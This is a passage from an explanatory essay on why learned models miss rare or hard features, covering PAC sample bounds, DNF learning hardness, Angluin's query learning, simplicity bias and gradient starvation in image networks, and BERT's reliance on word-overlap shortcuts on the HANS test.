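Dropping several conditions together can cause more errors than the sum of the errors from dropping each one alone. Suppose no child has a valid card and every adult does. A model that ignores age then makes no errors, because the card condition refuses the same people. A model that ignores the card makes none either. But a model that ignores both will wrongly lend to every child with nothing overdue, so its error rate depends on how common those children are. A developer who checks conditions one at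 a time on ordinary data could conclude that the model needs neither.

### Rare cases in training and testing

If a kind of case occurs with frequency p, the probability that m independent examples include none is (1 − p)^m, or roughly e^(−pm). For a case that makes up one in 1,000 inputs, the probability is 37% for a training set of 1,000 examples and 5% for a set of 3,000. A learner is more likely to leave out at least one term when a rule has many rare terms. If ten different kinds of case each have a frequency of one in 1,000, a set of 3,000 examples has about a 40% chance of containing no examples of at least one kind.

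A single example may also be too little to learn from. If the log contains only one film lent to a 12-year-old with a parent's signature, the reason for the loan could be the signature, the child's address or the day of the week. The learner needs more cases to tell which.

A developer can use the same formula to bound the failure rate of a model that made no errors in testing. A model with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so passing all n tests rules out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

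| Tests without a failure | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Failures still possible per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above about 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | above about 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | above about 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | above about 0.0001% | 1 |

The failures that remain possible may be concentrated in one group. If children with good cards make up 0.2% of visitors, a model that wrongly lends to all of them still has a 13.5% chance of passing 1,000 tests. The bound also holds only if later inputs come from the same distribution as the tests. If the library starts a school programme and children become a third of its visitors, the earlier clean record gives almost no information about the new error rate.

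### Whether a learner actually drops a rare term

The dropped-term proof shows that a learner can leave out a rare term and still meet the PAC criterion, but not that any particular learner will. The elimination algorithm keeps true conditions even when it has no evidence for them, and neural networks are also more likely to learn some of the rules that fit their data than others. Their tendency towards simpler functions could lead them to a formula with fewer terms, but it could also lead them to the intended rule if leaving out an exception makes the rule harder for the network to represent.

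More data can make a term hard to leave out even when its effect on accuracy stays small. A case that occurs in one of every 1,000 examples appears about 100 times in a set of 100,000. A learner that has to match every training example must answer these 100 cases correctly. It might learn the term, or it might memorise the cases individually and fail on new ones.

György and colleagues prove a result that comes closer to a prediction, for learners with symmetries. In these learners, a change to the training data produces a matching change in the learned rule. For example, if someone swaps all the "yes" and "no" labels, many networks will learn the same rule with its answers swapped. The order of the inputs also makes no difference to standard fully connected networks.

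The first section's two rules for comparing binary numbers are "left is at least as large as right" and "left is larger than right". Exchanging the two numbers and then swapping the labels turns one rule into the other, so a learner with both symmetries has no built-in preference for the correct one. Only examples with equal numbers distinguish the rules. For uniform 32-digit numbers, György and colleagues' theorem implies that such a learner has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to find the exact rule if it sees fewer than about 2.1 billion examples. This limit does not apply to a learner that already favours the correct rule.

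### The computational difficulty of DNF formulas

The obstacle so far has been missing information, but learners of DNF formulas also need enough time to find a formula that fits the data. With 30 facts and ten terms, the sample bound shows that about 33,000 examples are enough to reach 1% error with 95% confidence. But there are around 10^143 ways to write the formula, far too many to try.

The difficulty depends partly on the form of the answer. If the learner must output a formula with three terms, the task is as hard as colouring a graph with three colours. A graph is a network of nodes joined by edges, and a colouring is valid if no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. A graph can be turned into a learning problem by giving each node a yes-or-no fact. Each node then gets an accepted example in which only its fact is false, and each edge gets a refused example in which only the facts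 of its two end nodes are false. A three-term formula fits all these examples exactly when a valid colouring exists, with one term for each colour. Researchers know of no fast method for such colouring problems, and most believe none exists.

The task becomes easy if the learner may write the rule in a different form. "Card, nothing overdue and 16 or over, or card, nothing overdue and a signature" means the same as "card, and nothing overdue, and either 16 or over or a signature". The second version is an AND-rule made of small "or" statements, so the elimination algorithm can learn it. This works for any fixed number of terms, but the running time grows quickly with that number.

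Servedio's survey of November 2025 reports no polynomial-time algorithm that learns formulas with many terms from random examples under every distribution. (A polynomial running time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size.) The fastest known method takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of the number of facts. Chen and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long terms. Under uniform inputs, a learner can drop them with little loss of accuracy, but under another distribution they may determine many answers and still be hard to find.

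Proofs that no fast algorithm exists all rest on unproven assumptions, and one of these, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle with n yes-or-no settings and a list of requirements. Each requirement names three settings, at least one of which must be right. The hypothesis was that solving these puzzles takes time exponential in n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the result, and the proof is formalised in the proof-checking language Lean. OpenAI had announced its own refutation on October 26.

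Some results about learning have therefore lost their support. Servedio cites one from 2023 that used a version of the hypothesis to show that learners that must output DNF formulas need more than polynomial time. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (July 2026) relied on the hypothesis for its result about circuits built only from "and" and "or". These conclusions may still be true, but they now need another argument.

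The main evidence that DNF formulas are hard to learn does not depend on the hypothesis. The colouring argument needs only the weaker assumption that such puzzles have no polynomial-time solution, and the new algorithms are not that fast. Amit Daniely and colleagues showed that if certain random SAT puzzles are hard to recognise in polynomial time as unsolvable, then no polynomial-time method can learn DNF formulas with a modestly growing number of terms, whatever form its answer takes. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) still builds on this connection. The field has replaced a failed assumption before, when an earlier version of the argument used a stronger one that other researchers soon disproved.

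The practical effect on learning is also small for now. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. The theory could still change quickly. OpenAI's system solved many open problems in the autumn of 2026, some of which Gasarch (2026) discusses in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, and Servedio's account of DNF learning predates those solutions.

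A fast algorithm for DNF formulas would not remove the statistical limit, because it would still need examples on which the matching formulas differ.

### Exact learning with queries

A learner that can ask questions does not have to wait for rare cases to turn up. In Dana Angluin's 1988 exact-learning model, there is no distribution over inputs and the learned rule must have no errors, but the learner can ask a teacher two kinds of questions. In a membership query, it chooses an input and asks for the correct answer. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete rule, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, which is an input the rule gets wrong.

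Suppose the learner has found the library's age term but not its signature term. It proposes "valid card, nothing overdue and 16 or over". The teacher returns a 12-year-old who lives in town, has a valid card, nothing overdue and a parent's signature, and should get the film. The learner then changes the child's remaining facts one at a time:

- Without a valid card, the answer becomes "refuse", so the card matters.
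- With something overdue, the answer becomes "refuse", so this matters too.
- Without a signature, the answer again becomes "refuse", so the signature matters.
- With an address outside town, the answer stays "lend", so the address does not matter.

Four membership queries recover the whole term, regardless of how many 12-year-olds visit the library. When no condition requires a fact to be false, Angluin's algorithm needs one counterexample per term and, for each term, at most one membership query per fact. A formula with ten terms over 30 facts therefore takes at most ten counterexamples and 300 membership queries.

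General DNF formulas are harder to learn, even with queries. The best running times from 1992 grew exponentially with the number of terms, k. Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues (2025) made the first improvement since then in *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries*, reducing the exponent to roughly the square root of k. A polynomial-time learner can now handle about (log n)² terms, up from about log n, where n is the number of facts. Their algorithm uses membership queries to find the "stem" of each term, a part that lacks at most 2k of the term's conditions, and then works out the rest.

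This model is powerful largely because the teacher can produce counterexamples. A real teacher often cannot compare two rules on every input. Angluin showed that random examples can replace an equivalence query, but the learner then accepts a proposed rule after a run of tests produces no counterexample, and it has only the PAC guarantee. If the tests include no child with a signature, the learner stops too early.

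### Queries to a trained network

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, reversed the method by using a trained recurrent network as the teacher. A recurrent network reads a string one character at a time and updates an internal state after each. The researchers used Angluin's L* algorithm to query each network and look for a finite automaton, a simple machine with a limited number of states, that described its behaviour.

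Membership queries were easy because the researchers could run any string through the network. For equivalence queries, they built a simplified model of the network by grouping its internal states. When this model and L*'s proposed automaton classified a string differently, they ran that string through the network. If the automaton was wrong, the string was a counterexample. Otherwise, they split the groups more finely and continued. The search therefore targeted strings on which two plausible descriptions of the network differed.

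One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the queries showed that it also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an "@". Random sampling found no new counterexamples in 400 seconds. The 2,000 correct test results ruled out only failure rates above about 0.15%, and only for the mix of strings in the test set.

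The network correctly rejected "0ch.nom" and "9s.not", so it had not simply dropped the "@" condition. Weiss and colleagues concluded that it had learned a much more complicated rule than intended. They had made the invalid training strings by altering valid addresses in up to nine places, so strings whose only fault was a missing "@" may have been uncommon. They did not test this explanation.

A second network had learned to check whether every opening parenthesis in a string had a matching closing one. It made no errors on about 44,600 training strings, but the queries found an unbalanced string that it accepted, which random sampling again missed.

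Other networks in the study had learned their rules. For seven standard test languages, the method recovered the correct automaton from every network in under two seconds. In another set of experiments, on 54 randomly generated languages, it recovered exactly the intended language 36 times. A highly accurate network could thus have learned either the full rule or an incomplete version of it, and the queries helped to tell which. The queries cannot certify a network, because the automaton and the simplified model may agree with each other while both differ from the network. Someone who knows the intended rule also has to notice that "25.net" is not an email address.

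### Whether reasoning requires exact learning

György and colleagues argue that developers should aim for exact learning in AI systems that reason. Logical deduction has a definite correct answer for every properly stated problem. Developers of a general-purpose system do not know which problems people will give it, so a good average on one distribution is not enough. Doing well on every distribution means being correct on every input, because if the system gets any inputs wrong, some distribution consists entirely of those inputs.

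They illustrate the gap with a rule that accepts a single input out of 2^d and a rule that accepts nothing. With d = 100 facts, the first rule is a DNF formula with one term of 100 conditions, and by the dropped-term proof, a PAC learner can ignore that term. To tell the two rules apart reliably, a learner given uniformly random examples has to see a substantial share of all 2^100 inputs. This follows from their lower bound of 1/(2p) examples, which is nearly the best possible, because multiplying it by about the logarithm of the number of candidate rules gives enough examples.

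Carefully chosen examples can overcome these limits. A linear rule adds up weighted facts and compares the total to a threshold. György and colleagues prove that at most 2d + 2 well-chosen examples, where d is the number of facts, are enough to teach such a rule to a learner that places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Learning to compare two 32-digit numbers then takes 130 examples instead of billions. However, the examples have to suit both the rule and the learner, and the researchers expect an ordinary multilayer network to do very poorly with the same 130.

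Earlier researchers had trained a network on logic puzzles from one generator and found that its near-perfect accuracy did not carry over to puzzles from another. György and colleagues also trained a model to write out each new fact it derived as it worked through a deduction. Its accuracy was 100% on puzzles from the first generator and 99.9% on puzzles from the second. This was a large improvement, but a model that gets one answer in a thousand wrong has not learned the rule exactly.

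The most direct objection is that existing methods keep improving and may become reliable enough without a change of goal. The failures that György and colleagues cite, such as GPT-4's 0.6% success rate on travel planning, come from older models. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that a trained model can find long, correct deductions at the frontier of mathematics. It does not show that the model reasons without errors, since the model can try again when Lean rejects a faulty proof.

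One alternative to exact learning is to have a learned component only suggest steps and a conventional program check them. The learned component's mistakes then waste time but do not lead to wrong conclusions. György and colleagues accept this for games and formal mathematics, but they object that most problems are stated in ordinary language. A learned component must first translate these problems, and a translation error can make the program prove the wrong statement. One translation system they cite was correct on 76% of problems similar to its training data and 46% of others.

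Another objection is that nobody could confirm that a network had learned a rule exactly. Testing every pair of 32-digit binary numbers would take 2^64 trials, about 18 billion billion. György and colleagues reply that a goal can guide the design of training methods even when success is hard to verify. They add that researchers can deliberately search for failures or prove properties of a network mathematically.

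Exactness matters most where a single error could be catastrophic, which is the concern György and colleagues raise about systems that act more independently. It also matters a great deal where someone can choose the inputs. An error that random inputs would trigger once in four billion times is negligible for most purposes, but with two numbers of equal length, someone looking for the error can trigger it by entering the same number twice.

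## Why image networks rely on the simpler of two features

When several rules fit the training data, the training procedure determines which one the model learns. Neural networks tend to learn simpler functions among those that fit, which researchers call simplicity bias. This bias may explain why the network in the stars and moons example used position instead of shape. It can also keep a network from using a feature that is visible in every training example, so rarity is not the only reason part of a rule goes unlearned.

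### Images that join a digit and a photograph

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, combined handwritten digits from MNIST with small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Each image in the resulting dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, has a digit in one half and a photograph in the other. Every image in the first class pairs a zero with a car, and every image in the second pairs a one with a truck. A network could therefore classify all 50,000 training images correctly by using the digit, the photograph or both, so these images can't show which rule it learned.

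The researchers used a randomisation test to find out which half of each image the networks relied on. They replaced the digit in each test image with a randomly chosen one and kept the photograph and the correct answer the same. A network that uses only the digit would then do no better than guessing, while one that uses only the photograph would score the same as before. They also repeated the test with random photographs instead of random digits.

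The table shows results for four widely used image networks. A score of 1 means the network's outputs separate the two classes perfectly, and 0.5 is chance level.

| Network | Ordinary test | Random photographs | Random digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

All four networks relied on the digit alone. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when Shah and colleagues trained it on the photographs without the digits, so the photographs were not too difficult to learn. Other pairs of digits and objects gave the same result. Random photographs barely changed the networks' confidence, so a safeguard that flags low confidence would miss a zero joined to a truck.

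Later researchers have found the same reliance on the simpler feature. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), accuracy was about 48% when the digits were random and 99.9% when the photographs were random. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extended the experiment to ten classes, each with its own digit and kind of object, and the network again relied mainly on the digit.

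The experiment shows that the network relies more on the digit than on the photograph. This is a mistake only if the developer wanted a network that recognises vehicles, since nothing in the data makes the photograph part of the intended rule. The ordinary test cannot show whether the network recognises vehicles, because it pairs digits and photographs in the same way as the training set.

### Simple features that are less accurate

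Shah and colleagues also built artificial data in which they could control how simple each feature was. Every example was a list of numbers. One number was positive for the first class and negative for the second, so a single cut-off point separated the classes. Each of the other numbers fell into one of five bands that alternated between the classes, so a network needed four cut-off points to use it.

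Any of these numbers was enough to classify every example correctly. The trained networks used only the simple one, which has a single cut-off point, even when the data contained 249 banded ones. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100% accuracy using the banded features and the same number of examples. Shah and colleagues proved that when a small network with one hidden layer is trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, it puts far more weight on the simple feature than on a more complex one that is just as predictive.

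In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature uninformative in 10% of examples, so a network using it alone could score at most 95%. The other features had seven bands each and were still perfectly predictive. The networks again relied on the simple feature and scored 94 to 95% on new examples, although they could reach 100% when that feature was absent. The researchers had tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network and kept the best.

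This result is harder to explain by a lack of evidence than the one from Bench-Capon's welfare data, where only about one claimant in 2,400 failed the distance condition alone. With 40,000 training examples, the simple feature was uninformative in about 4,000, where only the banded features could give the answer. Training accuracy was 98 to 99.9%, so the networks fitted most of these examples, but they did not learn a rule that worked on new ones.

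### Attempts to make networks use the second feature

On MNIST-CIFAR, Shah and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which a network also learns from images altered slightly to fool it. Accuracy on altered images rose from almost zero to 98 or 99%, but the researchers report that the networks still ignored the photograph. (One column of their results has a heading that implies the opposite. It is probably mislabelled, because it contradicts both their text and their other experiments.)

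The researchers tested other remedies only on the artificial data. Changing the optimiser, activation function or starting weights made no difference, and neither did dropout or weight decay, two standard ways of preventing overfitting. Combining the predictions of up to ten networks did not help when the simple feature was noisy, because the networks all relied on it and made the same mistakes. Starting from a network that already used the banded features helped somewhat, but the network still came to rely partly on the simple feature once it was available.

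A thesis from September 2026 describes a method that did get a small network to use the photographs. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, started from the fact that each layer's weights form a matrix, which mathematicians can break down into directions ordered by how strongly the layer responds to them. In the first layer of a network trained on MNIST-CIFAR, the two strongest directions were digit detectors. Yunis's method has three steps:

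1. Train the network normally and record the three strongest directions in each weight matrix.
2. Reset the weights and train again on the same images, while preventing the network from using the recorded directions.
3. Add the new network's strongest directions to the list and repeat.

Yunis tested each network by replacing one half of the image, either the digit or the photograph, with one from the other class. After the first round, swapping the digits made nearly every answer wrong, while swapping the photographs had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors in more than 70% of cases, and swapping the digits caused fewer errors than random guessing would.

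Shah and colleagues had got networks to use the complex features by deleting the simple one, which required knowing what it was. Yunis did not need to know this and left the data unchanged. A network of this size could therefore learn the photograph and benefit from it, but ordinary training had not led it to do so.

However, the later networks were less accurate on ordinary held-out images. They turned to the photograph as the method blocked more and more of the digit signal, rather than adding it to a working digit detector. A developer comparing the rounds by ordinary accuracy would choose the first network. To choose a later one, the developer would have to know beforehand that they wanted a network that uses the photograph.

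The method also brought little benefit in larger networks. Yunis trained groups of image networks and tested how well their internal features worked for classifying a different collection of photographs. Groups trained with blocked directions scored 30.4%, compared with 29.8% for groups that differed only in their random starting weights. Penalising networks for internal activity similar to that of earlier networks raised the score to 35.7%, but this second method did not improve language models.

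### How the training signal fades

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. For each example, there is a direction in which changing the weights would reduce that example's loss fastest. The training procedure averages these directions over many examples and moves the weights accordingly. If a fraction p of the examples are decisive cases for some condition, then

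average pull = (1 − p) × (average pull of the other cases) + p × (average pull of the decisive cases)

A rare case therefore affects training in proportion to both its frequency and how wrong the network is about it. With the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, each example pulls on the network's output with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The strength is 0.5 when that probability is 50%, and 0.01 when it is 99%.

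If just one of 2,400 welfare claimants fails only the distance condition, that claimant contributes 1/2,400 of the total pull at the start, when the network gives everyone a probability of about 50%. Later, the network might give the right answer a probability of 99% for the other 2,399 claimants but only 1% for this one. The others then have a combined pull of about 24, and this claimant has a pull of 0.99, or 4% of the total. If the probability for the others rises to 99.99%, their combined pull falls to 0.24 and this claimant accounts for about 80% of the total.

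So a rare mistake has little influence early in training but can dominate later, if training continues long enough. By then, the network may correct the mistake by memorising that claimant's irrelevant details instead of learning the condition. (These sums compare only the strength of the pulls and ignore that they can point in different directions.)

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained in the usual way to tell blond hair from dark hair in celebrity portraits. Hair colour was related to gender in the training data, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the pictures. The network scored 94.6% on average but 40.4% on blond men. If the test pictures had the same mix as the training set, the mistakes on blond men would lower overall accuracy by only half a percentage point.

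Frequency cannot explain the MNIST-CIFAR result, because every image contains an informative photograph. Once the network can use the digit alone to give the correct answer a probability of 99.9%, the training signal from each image, whatever else it contains, shrinks to 0.001, the gap between that probability and 1. That is too little for the network to learn to use the photograph. Pezeshki and colleagues call this effect gradient starvation.

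By their definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength interact during training. The proof assumes a network so wide that its output depends almost linearly on its weights, and it covers only two features and two classes. In a small experiment, the researchers shifted a set of points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes. A network with 500 hidden units used both coordinates before the shift but only one afterwards, and neither longer training nor standard remedies changed that.

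Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can learn to predict the best moves in the book by following the arrows, and after that nothing in training pushes it to learn chess, although the book contains the information it would need.

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty for large output values. This keeps the network's predictions from becoming almost certain, so the training examples continue to change its weights and it can still learn other features. The researchers tested it on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell whether a digit is below five. Colour agreed with the given label in 80 to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Because a quarter of the labels were wrong, a network that used shape perfectly would score 75%.

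| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary, on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned colour, but it also learned shape and usually classified by shape when the two disagreed. On the portraits, a variant of the method raised accuracy on blond men from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. Single-failure training involved a similar trade-off for the welfare networks.

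The Colored MNIST figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers used the test conditions to choose the strength of the penalty. Yunis adds that the method needs data in which the simple feature does not always predict the label. That rules out MNIST-CIFAR, where the digit always does.

### When a longer rule is worth its cost

Both mechanisms explain why a feature may go unlearned, but they don't say how much data a network needs before it starts using the feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose an answer based on data compression. Imagine two people who both have a set of images, only one of whom has the labels. That person wants to send the labels in as few bits as possible. One way is to send a rule for predicting them, followed by whatever information is needed to correct its predictions.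 The total cost for N examples is

total bits = bits to describe the rule + N × (average bits per label, given the rule)

A label costs −log2(q) bits if the rule gives it a probability of q. That is one bit at 50%, 0.074 bits at 95% and nothing at 100%. A more complicated rule takes more bits to describe, but it may save some on every label. A learner that minimises the total will switch to it when

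N × (bits saved per example) > extra bits needed to describe the rule

If a feature takes 1,000 extra bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the learner adds it once there are more than 10,000 examples. With fewer examples, the description is shorter without it.

To apply this to networks, Marty and colleagues had to measure the length of a rule that nobody has written down. They trained networks on larger and larger sets in which only one feature was informative. At each size, they measured how much worse the network predicted new labels than the final network did, then added up these differences. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The theory takes the difficulty of each feature alone and predicts which one a network will rely on when both are present, so it doesn't explain why colour is easier for a network to learn than shape.

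The researchers used small networks to test the prediction on two versions of Colored MNIST. In the first version, shape always gave the correct label and colour agreed with it 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape, the intended rule, when trained on many.

In the second version, more data led networks away from using shape. The images came from two equally large groups. Red meant "five or above" in one group and "below five" in the other, so colour was useless to a network that could not tell the groups apart. A network could identify the group from a strip of pixels at the edge of each image, which held one of 50 patterns that appeared only in that group. The researchers had also reversed 15% of the labels before adding the colours, so a network that used only shape could reach at most 85% accuracy. A network that memorised all 100 patterns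 could read the colour correctly and get every label right.

The networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but switched to the patterns and colours when trained on more. The switch improved their accuracy on the training distribution, but the new rule would fail on images from a new group with other patterns. Similarly, the most accurate rule for the skin-lesion network used doctors' ink marks and was not the intended one. Thus, both too little and too much data can keep a network from using the intended feature.

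Marty and colleagues varied how reliable the features were and how many patterns a network had to memorise. Across these settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The match is close, but the evidence comes from networks with two hidden layers and one simple task. The theory also assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features. Real networks switched gradually and used a mixture near the switching point.

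### The welfare rule in bits

Bench-Capon's welfare rule can illustrate the calculation. The figures below are for an idealised learner that minimises total bits. Nobody has measured whether his networks behaved this way.

By his arithmetic, a rule that tests four of the six conditions accepts 1,225 of the 2,400 claimants, 25 of them wrongly. Its refusals are all correct, so those labels cost nothing. Among the accepted claimants, 1,200 out of 1,225 are eligible, so the best the learner can do is to give each a probability of about 98%. Each eligible claimant then costs 0.03 bits, and each of the 25 exceptions costs 5.6 bits. In total:

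1,200 × log2(1,225/1,200) + 25 × log2(1,225/25) ≈ 36 + 140 = 176 bits

The full rule predicts every label, so it doesn't need these extra bits. With 2,400 examples, the learner therefore adds the two missing conditions only if it can describe them in fewer than 176 bits. With 50,000 examples of the same mix, that limit rises to about 3,670 bits. If describing the conditions took 1,000 bits, the learner would omit them at 2,400 examples and include them at 50,000.

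The mix of cases matters as much as their number. In the single-failure data, a four-condition rule wrongly accepts 400 of 2,400 claimants, a penalty of about 1,300 bits. In the original mix, with the ranges used in the replication, it wrongly accepts only about 6 in 2,400, so the penalty is about 55 bits at 2,400 examples and 1,140 at 50,000. On these figures, 2,400 single-failure cases favor learning the conditions slightly more than 50,000 cases of the original mix do.

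The replication's networks differed in the same direction, but by much more. Their intermediate scores on the age and distance tests also show that a real network can learn part of a condition, whereas the learner in this example learns both conditions or neither.

### Architecture or optimisation

Researchers disagree about where simplicity bias comes from. One explanation is optimisation, the process that adjusts the weights. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) describes earlier work in which a simple linear classifier could match most of a network's progress at the start of training, and the network learned more complex functions later. Gradient starvation is also an optimisation explanation, because it depends on the loss becoming small before the network has learned the second feature.

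The other explanation is the network's architecture, or structure, which includes its activation functions, the simple operations that units apply to their inputs. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of untrained networks, which tend to compute simple functions even though their weights are random. If most settings of the weights produce simple functions, almost any method of searching for weights that fit the data is likely to find a simple function.

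Supporters of the architectural view can also cite networks trained without gradients. Lai and Jin report that these networks reached test accuracies comparable to those of networks trained in the standard way. This is evidence that gradient descent is not essential for good generalisation, but weaker evidence about simplicity bias, because two networks can have equal accuracy and still use different features.

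The two explanations are compatible. In Pezeshki and colleagues' theory, a feature's initial strength depends on the network and the data, and training then leads the network to neglect the weaker feature. Changing either the network or its training can also affect which feature it uses. Teney and colleagues steered networks towards different image features by changing the activation function. Yunis did so by restricting the weight updates, though this also limits the functions the network can reach.

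### When the bias helps

Simplicity bias usually helps networks to generalise. Large networks can memorise even random labels, so they could also fit real data with an arbitrary rule that fails on new examples. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that gradient starvation protects a network from fitting weaker patterns that may be accidental, provided the strongest features in the training data remain reliable later. In the second Colored MNIST experiment, simplicity bias delayed a harmful rule, since networks used shape until they had enough data to make memorising the patterns worthwhile.

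Teney and colleagues tested how well the bias suits different tasks by using a program to search for activation functions that generalised better than ReLU. On four standard image-classification sets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the search brought little improvement. When it started from ReLU, it found a smooth version similar to one already widely used. The bias of ordinary networks is therefore close to ideal for these sets, at least when the test images resemble the training images.

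When the same networks had to predict a digit's value as a number instead of choosing a category, however, new activation functions raised accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 datasets in table form, ordinary networks often did worse than decision trees, and the new activation functions closed the gap. A small change in one table entry can reverse the correct answer, as when a welfare claimant turns 65, and a network biased towards smooth, simple functions has difficulty with such jumps.

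The best degree of simplicity bias can vary even among image tasks. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) tests networks based on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, using images that differ from their training data. On wildlife camera photographs, one type of network did better with a stronger preference for simplicity, while another type, whose initial preference was stronger than the first's, did better with a weaker one.

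## Sentence-inference models with equal scores and different rules

A simple shortcut can also score well in language tasks. In one standard task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and answering "yes" whenever the sentences use the same words is often correct. Simplicity bias may help explain why models adopt this rule. The image networks all relied on the same digit, but copies of one language model trained on the same sentences reached the same score with clearly different rules. Most of the evidence comes from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that is tiny by current standards.

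### The overlap shortcut

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and answers "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. Researchers often train models for this task on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs for which online workers wrote the hypotheses.

"The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it uses the same words as the first sentence. These two cases distinguish a model that uses word order from one that only compares words, which will predict "entailment" for both.

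McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, identified three shortcuts of this kind. With the broadest, lexical overlap, a model predicts "entailment" if every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The subsequence shortcut applies only when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and the constituent shortcut applies only when the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

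They also counted how often each shortcut gives the right answer in MNLI's training data. Lexical overlap was right in 2,158 cases and wrong in 261, so it works 89% of the time when it applies. The 261 exceptions make up only 0.07% of the training set. About half of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care". A model can handle these with a second shortcut about negation, which leaves about one training example in 3,000 as clear evidence against lexical overlap.

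### A test set where the shortcuts fail

McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They wrote ten sentence templates for each shortcut, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose the vocabulary so that any noun could plausibly be the subject or object of the verbs, because otherwise a model could reject "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. HANS has only two answers, "entailment" and "no entailment", so guessing scores 50%.

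BERT scored 84% on MNLI's ordinary test, which has three possible answers. The table shows its results on HANS, along with the training counts. The counts for lexical overlap include those for the two narrower shortcuts.

| Shortcut | Example where it fails | Training cases for / against | BERT where the shortcut is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
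| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

Three other models, all of a type older than BERT, scored at most 11% wherever a shortcut was wrong. BERT's failures were uneven. For premises like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly rejected the inference "The doctor resigned" about half the time, but it never rejected "The lawyer danced". It also scored 0% when the hypothesis was the premise with its subject and object swapped.

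HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. Online workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists scored 97% on HANS. But the workers did about equally well whether or not the correct answer was "entailment", so the shortcuts don't explain their mistakes.

BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed. Earlier work had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the examples in MNLI did not clearly show that this knowledge matters for inference.

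### Training on the missing cases

The researchers then added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT's accuracy rose to almost 100% on every part of HANS. Its score on the ordinary test went from 84.1% to 84.4%, so that test still gave almost no sign that the model's rule had changed. The welfare networks, by contrast, lost a little accuracy on their ordinary test after single-failure training.

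BERT could have achieved this by memorising the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the 30 kinds of example and testing the model on those six. Some of BERT's results follow.

| Kind left out of the added examples | Correct answer | MNLI only | With the other kinds added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" → "The artist mentioned the senators" | no entailment | 0% | 100% |
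| "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" → "The banker called the tourists" | no entailment | 18% | 84% |
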